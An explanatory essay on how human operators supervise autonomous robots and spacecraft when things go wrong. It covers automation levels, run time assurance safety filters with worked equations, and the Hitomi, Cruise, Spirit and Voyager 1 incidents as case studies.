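# Human supervision of autonomous robots when operations go wrong, and what operator expertise changes

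## Robots, their operators and off-nominal operations

An autonomous robot carries out a task without a person steering each movement. Satellites, driverless taxis and the tracked machines that map tunnels all work this way at least part of the time. Most still have an operator, who supervises the robot and can advise, redirect, stop or drive it. The operator has little to do while the task goes to plan, and supervision is really tested when the plan no longer fits the situation.

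A tracked robot exploring an unmapped tunnel slows at an intersection, makes a U-turn, drives into a dead end and stops. Its operator is somewhere else, watching a screen that shows a 3D map that grows as the robot's laser scanner sweeps the walls, the robot's planned path, video from its cameras, and a panel of status and error messages. The operator can press an emergency stop or place a waypoint on the map to give the robot a position to drive to. Waiting is also a serious option, because the robot may work its own way out. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, simulated this situation at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and allowed one waypoint per run. Waiting uses up exploration time, but an operator who places the waypoint badly cannot place another in that run.

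### What counts as off-nominal

Engineers call a system's intended, acceptable behaviour "nominal", and operation outside the conditions or behaviour its designers planned for "off-nominal". NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), an unapproved draft about spacecraft and other flight systems, defines an off-nominal state as one that is anomalous, degraded or failed. An anomaly is unexpected performance and a failure is unacceptable performance, so either can occur without the other. A cooler that runs out of coolant on schedule has failed, but its failure was expected and so is not an anomaly. An odd power reading is an anomaly but not a failure if the spacecraft loses no function. Operators usually encounter an anomaly first, when the robot does something unexpected and the cause may not yet be known.

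The robot in the dead end could be there because of a fault, such as a burnt-out track motor. It could also be there because the environment lies outside its design range. Every part may be working, but the passage is too narrow or too steep. A third possibility is a wrong assumption in the software or the plan. For example, a planner might treat a gap in the map as an open passage. In another of the tunnels that Jiang and colleagues designed, nothing has broken and the tunnel is ordinary, but the robot turns back into a long tunnel it has already covered when a shorter, unexplored one is available.

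NASA would count a wrong assumption in the software as a fault, since the cause lies inside the system. It deserves separate treatment because spares, the standard protection against broken parts, don't protect against it. A spacecraft may carry five reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the craft) when it needs only three, so that it can still turn if a wheel fails at random. The spares don't help if the wheel's design is flawed, because all five wheels have the same flaw. Similarly, a backup computer that runs the same software has the same wrong assumption.

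Real accidents also tend to have several causes, and which one investigators blame depends partly on how far back they look. The shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after overheating weakened a wing. The wing overheated because foam from the external tank had punched a hole in its leading edge, and for the tank's designers, the loss of foam itself needed explaining. In a robotic case, the pre-programmed spacecraft DART was supposed to rendezvous with a satellite in 2005 without help, but collided with it after a series of faults (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*).

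### Forms of human control

The human has the most control in direct driving, which is called remote driving when the human is somewhere else. The human controls the vehicle's motion, and the software mostly carries out commands. With waypoints, the human picks the places and the robot finds its own way between them. In remote assistance, the human has even less control and only gives advice. A distant human answers a question or suggests a path, while the robot's software still controls the motion. Approval requires the robot to propose an action and wait for the human to accept it. With override, the human stops a robot that is already acting or gives it a different command.

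A human operator is *in the loop* when the robot needs their approval to proceed, and *on the loop* when the robot proceeds by itself while they watch and can override it. If the operator is distracted, the robot stands still in the first case and keeps running in the second. The tunnel operator starts out on the loop but is effectively in the loop once the robot reaches a dead end it cannot leave by itself, and may not notice the change.

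Hobbs and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describe an on-the-loop design for satellites. A neural network picks the manoeuvres, and run time assurance software checks each command against safety limits and changes unsafe ones before they reach the thrusters. Besides watching, the human on the loop chooses which trained network to use, sets the safety limits, and can override the autonomy with scripted commands. Hobbs and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether operators do these jobs well through the prototype interface.

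The usual starting point for grading how humans and computers share control is Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviews how people control remote undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. Divers could only work to a limited depth, and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous submersible, so the question was how much of the work to give to a computer. The scale that engineers took from the report has ten levels. At level one the human does the whole job. On the next few levels the computer offers options, then narrows them down or recommends one. At level five it acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human intervenes in the time allowed. From level seven upwards the computer does the job by itself, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards.

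In the loop corresponds roughly to level five and on the loop to level six. The step between them is probably the most consequential on the scale, because a human who says nothing blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six. A single number for a whole robot can mislead, though, because different functions of the same machine can operate at different levels. The tunnel robot steers around rocks without human approval, but a human can still correct its choice of tunnel.

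According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation was creating more and more jobs with great responsibility and "very little to do".

### Handling an anomaly in five steps

A person or software has to detect the anomaly, diagnose it, choose a response, act, and verify the result. Either can do any of these steps, and most systems divide the steps between them.

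An automatic fault detector compares a measurement with a threshold, filters out false alarms and notifies the people or systems that need to respond. The filter often checks whether the problem persists. A "three-strike" counter, for example, raises the alarm only after repeated bad readings, so one corrupted measurement does not trigger a response. Jiang and colleagues similarly count their robot as having failed only after it has reached the trouble spot and stayed stuck for ten seconds. A shorter wait would flag pauses for replanning as failures, and a longer one would waste mission time.

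*Diagnosis* means locating and identifying the cause. Often the data are not enough to do this. Engineers call a set of components that would all produce the same symptoms an ambiguity group. The operator of the tunnel robot faces a similar problem on a larger scale, since a dead motor, an impassable floor and a planning error can all stop the robot from moving. The camera picture and the error panel may help the operator narrow down the cause.

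To choose a response, the person or program in charge works out which functions are compromised, how the trouble could spread, what the options are and how each would probably turn out. In automatic systems, the designers chose the response years earlier, and the detected event triggers it. This is fast, but the response is only as good as the designers' guess about what the event would mean.

Acting on a failure may mean restoring the lost function, for instance by rebooting a computer or switching to a spare. It may also mean hiding the failure from the rest of the system, as when three computers vote and two outvote the broken one. If neither works, the remaining option is to change the goal. A spacecraft in safe mode suspends its science and keeps only what it needs to survive, chiefly electrical power and a radio link to Earth. A driverless car that stops at the roadside is doing much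 the same, and this kind of fallback condition is called a safe state.

In the verification step, the operator checks that the response worked and corrects any expectations that turned out wrong. NASA's own list ends with this correction, which it calls "model adjustment". This step is easy to do badly. Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, criticise organisations whose definitions let engineers label any odd behaviour "in family", meaning within the normal range, once somebody has accepted or waived it, whether or not it meets the requirements. NASA warns of the same habit and connects it with the loss of both *Challenger* and *Columbia*. An operator who has watched a robot free itself five times could likewise fail to treat the sixth time as a warning.

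The steps do not always come in this order. A spacecraft commonly enters safe mode before anyone knows what went wrong, and diagnosis follows when there is time. A good response often requires knowing only which component to switch off, not yet why it failed.

### How much time there is

A response to a failure is useful only if it finishes before the damage is permanent. NASA defines the *time to criticality* as the time a failure's effects take to spread from their origin to the point where they irrevocably compromise a mission objective. The designer adds up the delays from the sensor, data transmission, the computer's processing cycle, the persistence filter, the decision and the action itself, and the total must be less than the time to criticality. If a human performs any of these steps, the total includes the time they take.

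When a robot is about to hit something, there may be only milliseconds to react. People need a couple of hundred milliseconds just to press a button they are waiting to press, and far longer to make sense of a screen, so nobody can step in that quickly. People have to contribute beforehand, through the robot's design, the limits the operator sets, or a decision not to send the robot down a particular passage.

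When a robot gets stuck, the operator has minutes to look at the cameras and assess the situation, since the robot is in no immediate danger and the harm from delay builds up gradually. Differences in operator skill can show most clearly at this timescale, because the operator has time to intervene well but also to intervene too soon.

An exchange with a distant spacecraft can take days. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. In Strickland (2025), *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, project manager Suzanne Dodd explained that a greeting sent at eight on Monday morning would get its answer at about eight on Wednesday morning. Four days before the milestone, Voyager's team learned that the probe's carrier signal was still arriving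 but contained no science or engineering data. They inferred from the signal that the antenna still pointed at Earth and the transmitter worked, so they suspected a separate computer that collects and formats the data. NASA expected the diagnosis to take weeks or longer. Ten questions, each depending on the previous answer, would take twenty days in signal travel time alone.

Distance and urgency are separate, however. A probe braking into orbit around another planet may have seconds to deal with a failed engine but hours to wait for advice, so deep-space missions handle faults on board during such manoeuvres. The time to respond can also run out long before anyone sees the harm. If a probe leaks propellant on its way to a planet, that time ends when too little is left for the work in orbit, perhaps years before the shortage shows. A small leak can be worse than a large one because it takes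 longer to detect.

A safe state is useful largely because it gives people time. Software reacts in a fraction of a second and puts the machine into a condition where it can wait, and people then have hours or days to think. This works only if the condition is stable. A tunnel robot can usually stand still without harm, but a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. As NASA points out, this approach also assumes an operations team that can diagnose the problem and bring the machine back.

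### What the operator has to know

Spare minutes help only an operator who understands the situation. This understanding is usually called *situation awareness*, and the common definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 divided it into perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives the example of a pilot, who perceives by reading the altitude and heading, and comprehends by combining such readings into a picture of how the flight is going. In the tunnel, perception is seeing that the robot has stopped. Comprehension is recognising that it has stopped at a dead end and is not just replanning. Projection is judging whether it will back out unaided in the next half-minute, and the choice between waiting and sending a waypoint depends mostly on that judgement.

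Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots, and they distinguish the awareness an operator has from the awareness the situation requires. While a capable robot crosses easy ground, the operator may need to know very little, and extra information only adds to the load. When the ground gets harder, the required awareness rises sharply and the operator may lag behind. Situation awareness latency is the delay between the moment a robot needs help and the moment the human realises it. If the robot needs help from the tenth second and the operator realises this at the fortieth, thirty seconds of the available time have passed before anyone starts to choose a response.

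Operators differ in how well they do this, and they can be expert in the robot, the task or the interface. An expert in the *robot* knows how this particular robot senses, decides and fails, for example that its planner often recovers on its own after a short pause. Psychologists would call this knowledge a mental model. An expert in the *task* knows the work, in this case which branches of a tunnel are worth exploring and what a dangerous slope looks like. An expert in the *interface* knows how to read the map, where error messages appear, and how to set a waypoint so that the robot ends up facing the right way.

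An operator may know the work environment, the robot or the interface without knowing the other two. A mine-rescue veteran may see at once that a passage leads nowhere but have no idea whether the robot can reverse out of it. A robotics engineer may know exactly why the planner has stalled but struggle to use an unfamiliar screen. General technical education doesn't guarantee any of these kinds of knowledge, so any comparison of "novices" with "experts" depends on which kind of experience the researchers counted.

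Researchers and engineers disagree about how much to rely on a human operator. Some argue that safety should depend on rules built into the robot, because software can check every command faster than a human can read it. Others argue that a human must handle situations the rules do not cover, because designers cannot write rules for situations they never imagined. Sceptics consider a standby operator a poor safeguard, because someone who has had nothing to do for hours is badly placed to take over in seconds.

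## The case for safety rules built into the robot

Drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. The engineering firm Exponent drew these figures from driving studies for an accident investigation published by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024). Software is much faster. Hobbs and colleagues timed the safety software from STARS, their satellite autonomy programme, on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, and in most configurations the slowest check they measured took well under two milliseconds.

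Software also doesn't tire, and it keeps working while a satellite is out of radio contact. There may not be enough operators, either. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, point out that the number of objects in space is growing too fast for agencies to keep training a team of operators for each spacecraft.

A less obvious advantage is that engineers can verify safety rules even when they can't verify the robot's main controller. In STARS the main controller is a neural network that learned to steer by trial and error in simulation. Nobody wrote out its logic, so engineers can't check it by reading it. They can sometimes prove things about a network directly. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that a network steering one satellite towards another in two dimensions would always dock eventually from anywhere in a bounded region, and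 would never arrive too fast. Hobbs and colleagues consider this state of the art, but the method works only for systems with few inputs and commands and fairly simple motion.

Run time assurance checks every command the network issues, so the network itself doesn't have to be verified. The check doesn't depend on where a command came from, so it can also protect the robot from unsafe commands given by a human operator. In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people steered a satellite mock-up with a joystick, and the software kept the mock-up's sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone.

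### How the filter works

Take a wheeled robot that must stop 2 m short of any obstacle and can brake at 2 m/s². Its state, $x$, consists of its measured distance to the obstacle, $d$, in metres, and its speed, $v$, in metres per second. Braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2 \times 2) = v^2/4$ metres, so the safety rule is

$$h(x) = d - 2 - \frac{v^2}{4} \ge 0.$$

The value of $h$ is the robot's spare distance in metres. At a measured distance of 10 m, the rule allows a top speed of 5.7 m/s, from which the robot needs 8 m to stop.

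A satellite needs many such rules. If there are $M$ of them, each has its own function $h_i$, where $i$ runs from 1 to $M$. The *safe set* $C_S$ contains every state that satisfies all the rules at once:

$$C_S = \{x : h_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, M\}.$$

The main controller sends a desired command, $u_{\text{des}}$. The filter passes on an actual command, $u_{\text{act}}$, which may or may not be the same. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common ways to choose it. A switching filter works like this:

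$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } \phi^{u_{\text{des}}}(x) \text{ stays in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi^{u_{\text{des}}}(x)$ is the path the robot would follow from state $x$ under the desired command, and $u_{\text{b}}$ is the command of a simpler backup controller that engineers have already verified. For the wheeled robot, the backup could be full braking. The robot would follow its main controller until the next command would break the rule, and then brake fully.

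An optimisation filter is gentler, because it changes the command as little as possible:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \underset{u \in \mathcal{U}}{\arg\min}\ \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands the hardware can carry out, and $u$ is a candidate from that set. The expression $\|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2$ is the squared size of the difference between the desired command and the candidate, and "arg min" means the candidate that makes it smallest. If the desired command is already acceptable, the difference is zero and the filter changes nothing.

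$BC_i$ is a *barrier constraint*, which limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, write it as

$$BC_i(x,u) = \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) + \sigma \ge 0.$$

The dot means rate of change, so $\dot{h}_i$ is how quickly $h_i$ rises or falls under command $u$. The function $\alpha$ increases with $h_i$ and is zero at the limit, where $h_i = 0$, so $h_i$ is allowed to fall quickly when it is far from the limit but not at all once it gets there. The constant $\sigma$ is optional, and a negative value adds a buffer. To calculate $\dot{h}_i$, the filter needs a model of the robot's motion, $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which $f$ describes how the state changes without any command and $g$ describes the effect of commands.

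For the wheeled robot, let $u$ be the commanded acceleration, with braking as a negative number. If $\sigma = 0$ and $\alpha(h)$ is simply $h$ per second, the barrier constraint works out as

$$u \le \frac{2h}{v} - 2.$$

Suppose the robot is 10 m from the obstacle, moving at 4 m/s, and its main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop, so $h = 4$ and the constraint allows no acceleration. The filter changes the command from 1 to 0, and the robot holds its speed. At $h = 0$ the constraint requires braking at 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. A command that satisfies the rule therefore always exists, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so the controller can be a neural network. It does assume that the measurements are right and that the brakes respond immediately and as modelled.

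### Rules for a satellite

The STARS team turned a hazard analysis into safety rules for a satellite that inspects another satellite at close range. The inspecting satellite must not collide with the other craft or wander too far away, must slow down as it approaches, and must keep its speed and rotation rate within limits. It must also follow a path on which it would drift clear if its thrusters failed. It has to keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, point its antenna towards a ground station when it needs to communicate, and turn its solar panels far enough towards the Sun to keep the battery charged. Its temperature and total fuel use must also stay within limits. The optimisation filter handles most of these rules together, while a switching filter handles those that don't fit the barrier form, such as the fuel limit.

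Spacecraft already have something similar in safe mode, which Hobbs and colleagues call a "rudimentary" form of run time assurance. Safe mode is a single response to many different problems, and it stops the spacecraft's work until people restart it. The newer filters aim to correct only the dangerous command and let the mission continue. They can also use less drastic ways to wait. The inspecting satellite, for example, can follow a closed elliptical path around the other craft without using fuel or risking a collision.

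When the STARS team trained networks with the filter running, the networks came to depend on it in risky states unless the training penalised each intervention. A filter meant as a last resort then becomes part of ordinary driving, and its mistakes matter more.

### How a robot can obey its rules and still fail

The wheeled robot in the earlier example is travelling at 5.7 m/s and measures the obstacle as 10 m away. If its sensor reads 3 m too long, the obstacle is really 7 m away. The robot brakes exactly as the rule requires, but it needs 8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. At contact, the sensor still reads 3 m and the software calculates that $h$ is zero, so the robot has followed its rule throughout. A wrong model has the same effect. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s², it would need 16 m to stop.

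The filter can also fail when the measurements are perfect, if no rule covers the hazard. It would let the robot drive into a hole in the floor between the robot and the obstacle, because $h$ doesn't include the hole. The proof covers only the hazards that somebody thought to write down.

Safety rules can conflict, so adding more does not always make a robot safer. Suppose a second robot follows close behind, and a designer adds a rule against braking harder than 1 m/s² to prevent a rear collision. When the first robot is 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 5.7 m/s, the obstacle rule requires braking at 2 m/s², so no command satisfies both rules. McQuinn and colleagues encounter this problem with a small satellite whose antenna, inspection sensor and solar panel are on three different faces. Turning one face in the required direction can turn another away from where it should point.

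Their solution is to let some rules bend. They add a *slack variable* $\delta_i$ to each rule that may give way, so that the filter solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 + \sum_i p_i \delta_i^2 \quad \text{subject to } BC_i(x,u) \ge \delta_i.$$

A negative $\delta_i$ loosens rule $i$, and $p_i$ is the penalty for doing so. McQuinn and colleagues suggest penalties as large as $10^{12}$, so that a rule is loosened only when the filter can find no other solution. At least one rule must have no slack. Allowing the other rules to loosen keeps the software from getting stuck, but someone has to decide beforehand which rule matters least.

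Finally, the robot may stop 2 m short of the obstacle, as the rule requires, and still be in a bad place to wait, such as on a level crossing.

### The loss of Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory, on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's official investigation, the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), traces the loss to a calculation error that the satellite's own protections allowed to grow.

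Hitomi tracked its orientation with a fast rotation sensor that drifted and a slower star tracker, which works out orientation from the positions of stars and didn't drift. The software compared the two, estimated the drift and subtracted it. After a large turn, the software restarted this estimate with settings that let it briefly jump too high, because a quick restart left more time for observing. Star-tracker data normally brought the estimate back down within minutes. This time the star tracker dropped out almost at once, probably because it had too few bright stars in view, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour. Hitomi was not turning, but the software calculated that it was and used the reaction wheels to counter the rotation, which made the satellite turn.

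The star tracker recovered within about four minutes and measured the true orientation correctly. However, the designers had programmed the software to ignore the star tracker whenever it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree. They did this because star trackers are occasionally noisy and the rotation sensor is usually accurate enough alone for a while. But at 21.7 degrees per hour, an error of one degree builds up in under three minutes. After that, the software kept rejecting the measurement that could have corrected the error.

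Hitomi also had a sun sensor, which could have revealed that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun. The designers left it out of the fault detection. It was accurate across a range of only 20 degrees, while the satellite's normal pointing covered 30, so they feared that it would trigger the safe state needlessly and interrupt observations. The fault detection relied instead on a Sun angle that the software calculated from its own estimate of the orientation. That angle therefore had the same error as the system it was used to check.

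The wheels gradually took up more spin than they could hold, and Hitomi switched to a safe state in which thrusters stop the rotation and turn the panels to the Sun. Controllers had uploaded new thruster settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended part of its structure and its balance changed. An operator at a support company was supposed to convert some negative numbers to positive ones by hand but failed to do so. The operator had used the tools before but never for this job, and there was no manual. Nobody checked the result in the simulator. Because the signs were wrong, the thrusters sped up the rotation instead of slowing it, and the solar panels broke off roughly half an hour after the switch. JAXA had no telemetry from this last stage and inferred it from simulations and an analysis of the structure.

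The error in the safe state had been on board for 27 days, and normal operation would not have revealed it. Machines seldom use their safe states, so people have few chances to notice when one doesn't work.

Ground staff didn't save Hitomi either. Between 05:49 and 10:04 that morning, they had 38 minutes of contact over three ground-station passes. The telemetry showed the wrong orientation and, in two of the passes, low power. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for missing star-tracker updates and decided that ground staff could deal with them, but the project didn't properly pass on the procedure. Hitomi is therefore poor evidence for relying on operators instead of rules, and a satellite with so little contact time needs good rules on board.

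### The Cruise pullover

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car was driving itself through San Francisco when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, when she had just landed in its lane. It started braking a quarter of a second before impact. A reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, so this first part of the accident is, if anything, an argument for faster software.

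After a collision, the car's software chose a response based on how severe it judged the impact to be, which depended partly on where the car had been hit. Just before impact, only the raised leg of the woman it hit was in view of the car's laser sensors, and the software recorded a frontal collision as a side collision. It therefore chose to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

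The car stopped, then set off again almost immediately. It was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled in its map, so the software didn't accept the position as a place to stop. The car drove about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging the woman underneath it. It stopped only when one rear wheel turned so differently from the others that the software registered a malfunction. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without investigating.

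Pulling over is a reasonable safe state after many faults, but it was the wrong one with a person under the car, and no rule kept the car still in that case. The designers had made the software respond to anything that wasn't clearly a vehicle as if it were a person, so its trouble recognising the pedestrian didn't affect what it did next. They hadn't been as careful about mistakes over where the impact was, which this default didn't cover.

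### How defenders of built-in rules can reply

One could reply that both machines had bad rules and that better ones were available. According to JAXA, a proper design might have given Hitomi a sun sensor with a wider view, which would have detected that the panels had turned more than 30 degrees from the Sun. The satellite would then have switched to a safe state that uses the reaction wheels, and a backup computer would have reset the faulty drift estimate, so Hitomi would not have needed its thrusters. A rule that a car must stay put after hitting a person, on whichever side, would have kept the Cruise car where it first stopped. Such a rule would leave more cars standing in traffic after light contact, but that seems acceptable. Engineers can also install an improved rule in every machine of the same type at once, whereas people have to learn the lesson one by one.

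This reply is convincing for past accidents, where investigators know which hazard needed a rule, but less so for future ones, because designers have to guess which hazards to write rules for.

Engineers can also build filters that tolerate some faults and errors. Hobbs and colleagues cite one that limits a spacecraft's rotation rate while handling abrupt changes in the spacecraft's state caused by faults. Another keeps its guarantee when unmodelled disturbances act on the vehicle, provided they stay below a known size.

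The simplest version of the same idea is a wider margin. If the wheeled robot's sensor may read up to 3 m too long, the designer can replace the 2 m in the rule with 5 m. At a measured 10 m, the robot may then do only 4.5 m/s, from which it stops in 5 m. If the obstacle is really at 7 m, the robot stops the intended 2 m short of it, but it still crashes if the sensor reads 6 m too long. The wider margin cuts the robot's speed by about a fifth in this example. It also makes the robot stop 5 m from every obstacle when the sensor is accurate, so the robot can't get close to anything it needs to inspect and may stop outside a narrow tunnel that it could safely pass through.

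The disagreement is largely about whether designers can know in advance how wrong their sensors and models may be. When they can, as with a well-tested brake on a known surface, the case for fixed rules is very strong, and a human would only slow things down. Otherwise, the safety guarantee depends on a guess about the size of those errors. Even when the guess is good, a cautious rule interrupts the work more often. Hitomi's designers left out the sun sensor to avoid such interruptions.

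### Operators who can change the rules

In STARS, the operator partly decides how much caution is right for a given mission. Besides setting the limits, operators can use the prototype interface to drag the satellite's safety rules into a different order of priority or switch individual rules off. A help card with a diagram explains each rule. The STARS team connected the interface to laboratory drones that imitate satellites, and changes on the screen altered the control system's behaviour in real time.

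There are good reasons to let operators adjust these rules. Hobbs and colleagues, in their earlier paper on trusted autonomy, note that the acceptable risk may differ greatly between missions, and that operators could switch between modes with wider and narrower safety buffers. An operator may also know that a rule doesn't fit the situation. If the wheeled robot won't enter a passage because of its 5 m margin, but a camera shows that the way is clear, reducing the margin is sensible.

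But an operator who reduces the 5 m margin takes over part of the designer's job, usually with less time for it. To reduce the margin safely, the operator has to know why it was set at 5 m. If it was there to cover a sensor error, a clear camera view isn't enough to justify reducing it, because the error may still be there at the next obstacle. The robot could pass safely through twenty tunnels on the narrower margin and still crash in a later one.

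Reordering the rule tiles on the screen also takes more understanding than it appears to. If an operator ranks radio contact above battery charge, the satellite may keep its antenna pointed at a ground station while its solar panels face away from the Sun. That could be the right choice for ten minutes but disastrous if it went on for several hours. The operator has to know which rules affect each other, how long the satellite can last in the new state, and when to change the order back. The STARS team also designed a timeline of the filter's past interventions, which could help with some of this.

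Switching a rule off is the most tempting option when the filter intervenes too often. The same earlier paper cites research in which pilots who got frequent false alarms turned off critical warning systems. It also cites a pilot who expected colleagues to abandon an automated system after a single mistake. An operator who has only seen a rule interrupt good work has little reason to keep it, even if the rule is meant for an event that happens once in several years.

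The operator who produced Hitomi's faulty thruster settings could change a safety system in this way and had general experience with the tools, but didn't know that this task required a change of sign. A simulation would have given the team a chance to see the mistake before the upload. An interface that lets operators change safety limits in real time could run such a simulation first, and could ask a second person to approve any change that removes a rule. This would slow real-time control somewhat, but few changes to a safety limit are too urgent to wait for a check.

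## The case for a human when the rules do not fit

Someone can agree that software should check every command and still think a robot needs people behind it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Built-in rules cover the conditions that designers foresaw.
2. Nobody foresees some anomalies.
3. Resolving an unforeseen anomaly takes a new hypothesis about the cause, facts that the robot's sensors can't supply, or a choice between goals.
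4. People can supply these things.

A robot that may meet unforeseen anomalies should therefore have people who can step in.

The claim that only people have the ability to do the job goes further than this argument, and better software could make that claim false. A separate claim, about authority, is that a person must take responsibility for some decisions even if a machine is better at making them. These three claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

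Spacecraft are a good test of the argument because nobody can inspect one in person. Two repairs by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) show in detail what people contributed.

### Spirit's restarts

The rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or *sol*, its radio signal dropped out 14 minutes early. Reeves and Neilson describe what followed in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*. They were the rover's software architect and the head of its fault protection, so they were partly investigating their own work.

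Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Commercial software kept a table of the stored files in the computer's working memory and never removed the entries for deleted files. The table grew until it used up the working memory, and the task writing a new file froze.

Spirit's automatic protection restarted the computer whenever it found a frozen task. But each restart rebuilt the same oversized table, so the next attempt to create a file froze the task again. By the second day Spirit was restarting over and over, with delays of 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour. The designers had included these delays to give people on Earth time to intervene. The frozen task also blocked the nightly shutdown, so the rover stayed on and drained its batteries.

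The engineers knew none of this at first. They could mostly see only whether a signal arrived, when, and at what data rate. They blamed the early dropout on bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Later a "beep", a short signal without data, got through on an antenna that didn't need pointing, so they suspected that the main antenna was pointing the wrong way. That afternoon an orbiter passing over Spirit also received nothing. The rover's link to orbiters used a separate radio and needed no pointing, so the engineers dropped the pointing theory.

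On the next sol, Spirit responded to a command sent at 7.8 bits per second, a rate it used only after a major fault. Four automatic responses could have changed the rate, but none seemed to fit the evidence. A failed clock was unlikely, for example, because the rover had turned on its radio at the right time. A fault in the main radio should not have affected the link to the orbiters. Restarts could explain the silence on both radios, but they didn't change the rate.

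Data from the third sol resolved the puzzle. Spirit had restarted many times, and each restart erased its record of the main antenna's position, so it couldn't point the antenna at the next scheduled contact. That triggered the response to a radio fault, which changed the rate. The engineers had considered restarts and a radio fault separately, but neither alone explained the evidence.

The electronics were also warmer and the battery charge lower than expected, which suggested that Spirit had been awake all night. The engineers commanded a shutdown and, fifty minutes later, a beep, which Spirit would send only if the shutdown had failed. The beep arrived. Spirit was loading different copies of its software and failing each time, so a corrupted copy was an unlikely cause. It was sending live data but nothing from flash memory, so the remaining possible causes were the flash memory, its file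 system or the software that read the files.

Spirit had a command for starting up in "crippled mode", without the flash file system, and its hardware could process that command without help from the software. The night before the fourth sol, a protective circuit disconnected the drained batteries, and the rover started up only when sunlight reached its solar panels. That sol, the engineers sent the command repeatedly for more than two and a half hours. It worked, and the rover's next shutdown was also successful.

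The engineers regained control after three sols, but the command's effect disappeared whenever the power went off, so they had to resend it each morning. On sol 27 they deleted a large number of old files, and Spirit started normally. On sol 32 they erased the flash memory in small pieces, checking the software copies after each one in case the hardware was faulty after all. Science resumed on sol 33, about two weeks after the first dropout.

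### Voyager 1's lost code

Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. It still executed commands and its radio signal still reached Earth, but the transmitter was repeating one pattern of ones and zeros. According to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer* (2023), the team ruled out other sources and traced the problem to the computer that packages the probe's data. The team tried to restart that computer in December, without success.

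NASA's accounts mention no automatic response to the fault. Engineers would normally have loaded a fix into the backup memory and switched to it, but the mission had abandoned that memory in 1981 because one bit in every word was stuck. Roeder (2024), in *Termination Shock*, describes how the engineers worked through the remaining possibilities. Switching between other primary and backup hardware changed nothing. By February they suspected an error in one of the computer's ten programs for formatting data, and decided to try the programs one by one. A similar tactic had fixed Voyager 2 in 2010.

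The software was too damaged to switch programs on command, so the engineers had to write directly into the memory. Their predecessors had avoided this "hardware poke" since launch, and old memos in the archive showed how much they feared it. The team sent the poke on 1 March and saw the result two days later. The engineer monitoring the data first reported no change, but one part of the signal was different. An engineer from the antenna network that communicates with deep-space probes decoded that part, and by 10 March the team had found that it was a readout of the computer's entire memory.

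One clue was the value 333B, which appeared repeatedly. Engineers had last filled the broken backup memory with 3333, and the stuck bits turned every copy into 333B.

The readout seems to have been partly luck. In a March post, soon after the event, NASA wrote that the purpose of the poke was to get the computer to bypass a corrupted section, which agrees with Roeder's account. NASA (2024) later described the readout as the purpose.

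The team compared the readout with a copy saved before the fault and found that one chip, which held 256 words or about 3% of the memory, had failed. Engineers couldn't determine whether an energetic particle had hit it or it had worn out after 46 years.

No free space was large enough for the lost code, so two software engineers, aged 70 and 28, divided it into sections, stored these in different places and corrected every reference to the old location. They had no simulator, and their printout of the original program was so poorly scanned that a B could look like an 8. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) reports that they sent the first part on 18 April and learned on 20 April that it had worked. By then the probe had sent no readable data for five months. A second repair followed in May, and JPL's *Voyager 1 Returning Science Data From All Four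 Instruments* (2024) announced normal science operations on 13 June, seven months after the fault.

### How well the argument holds up

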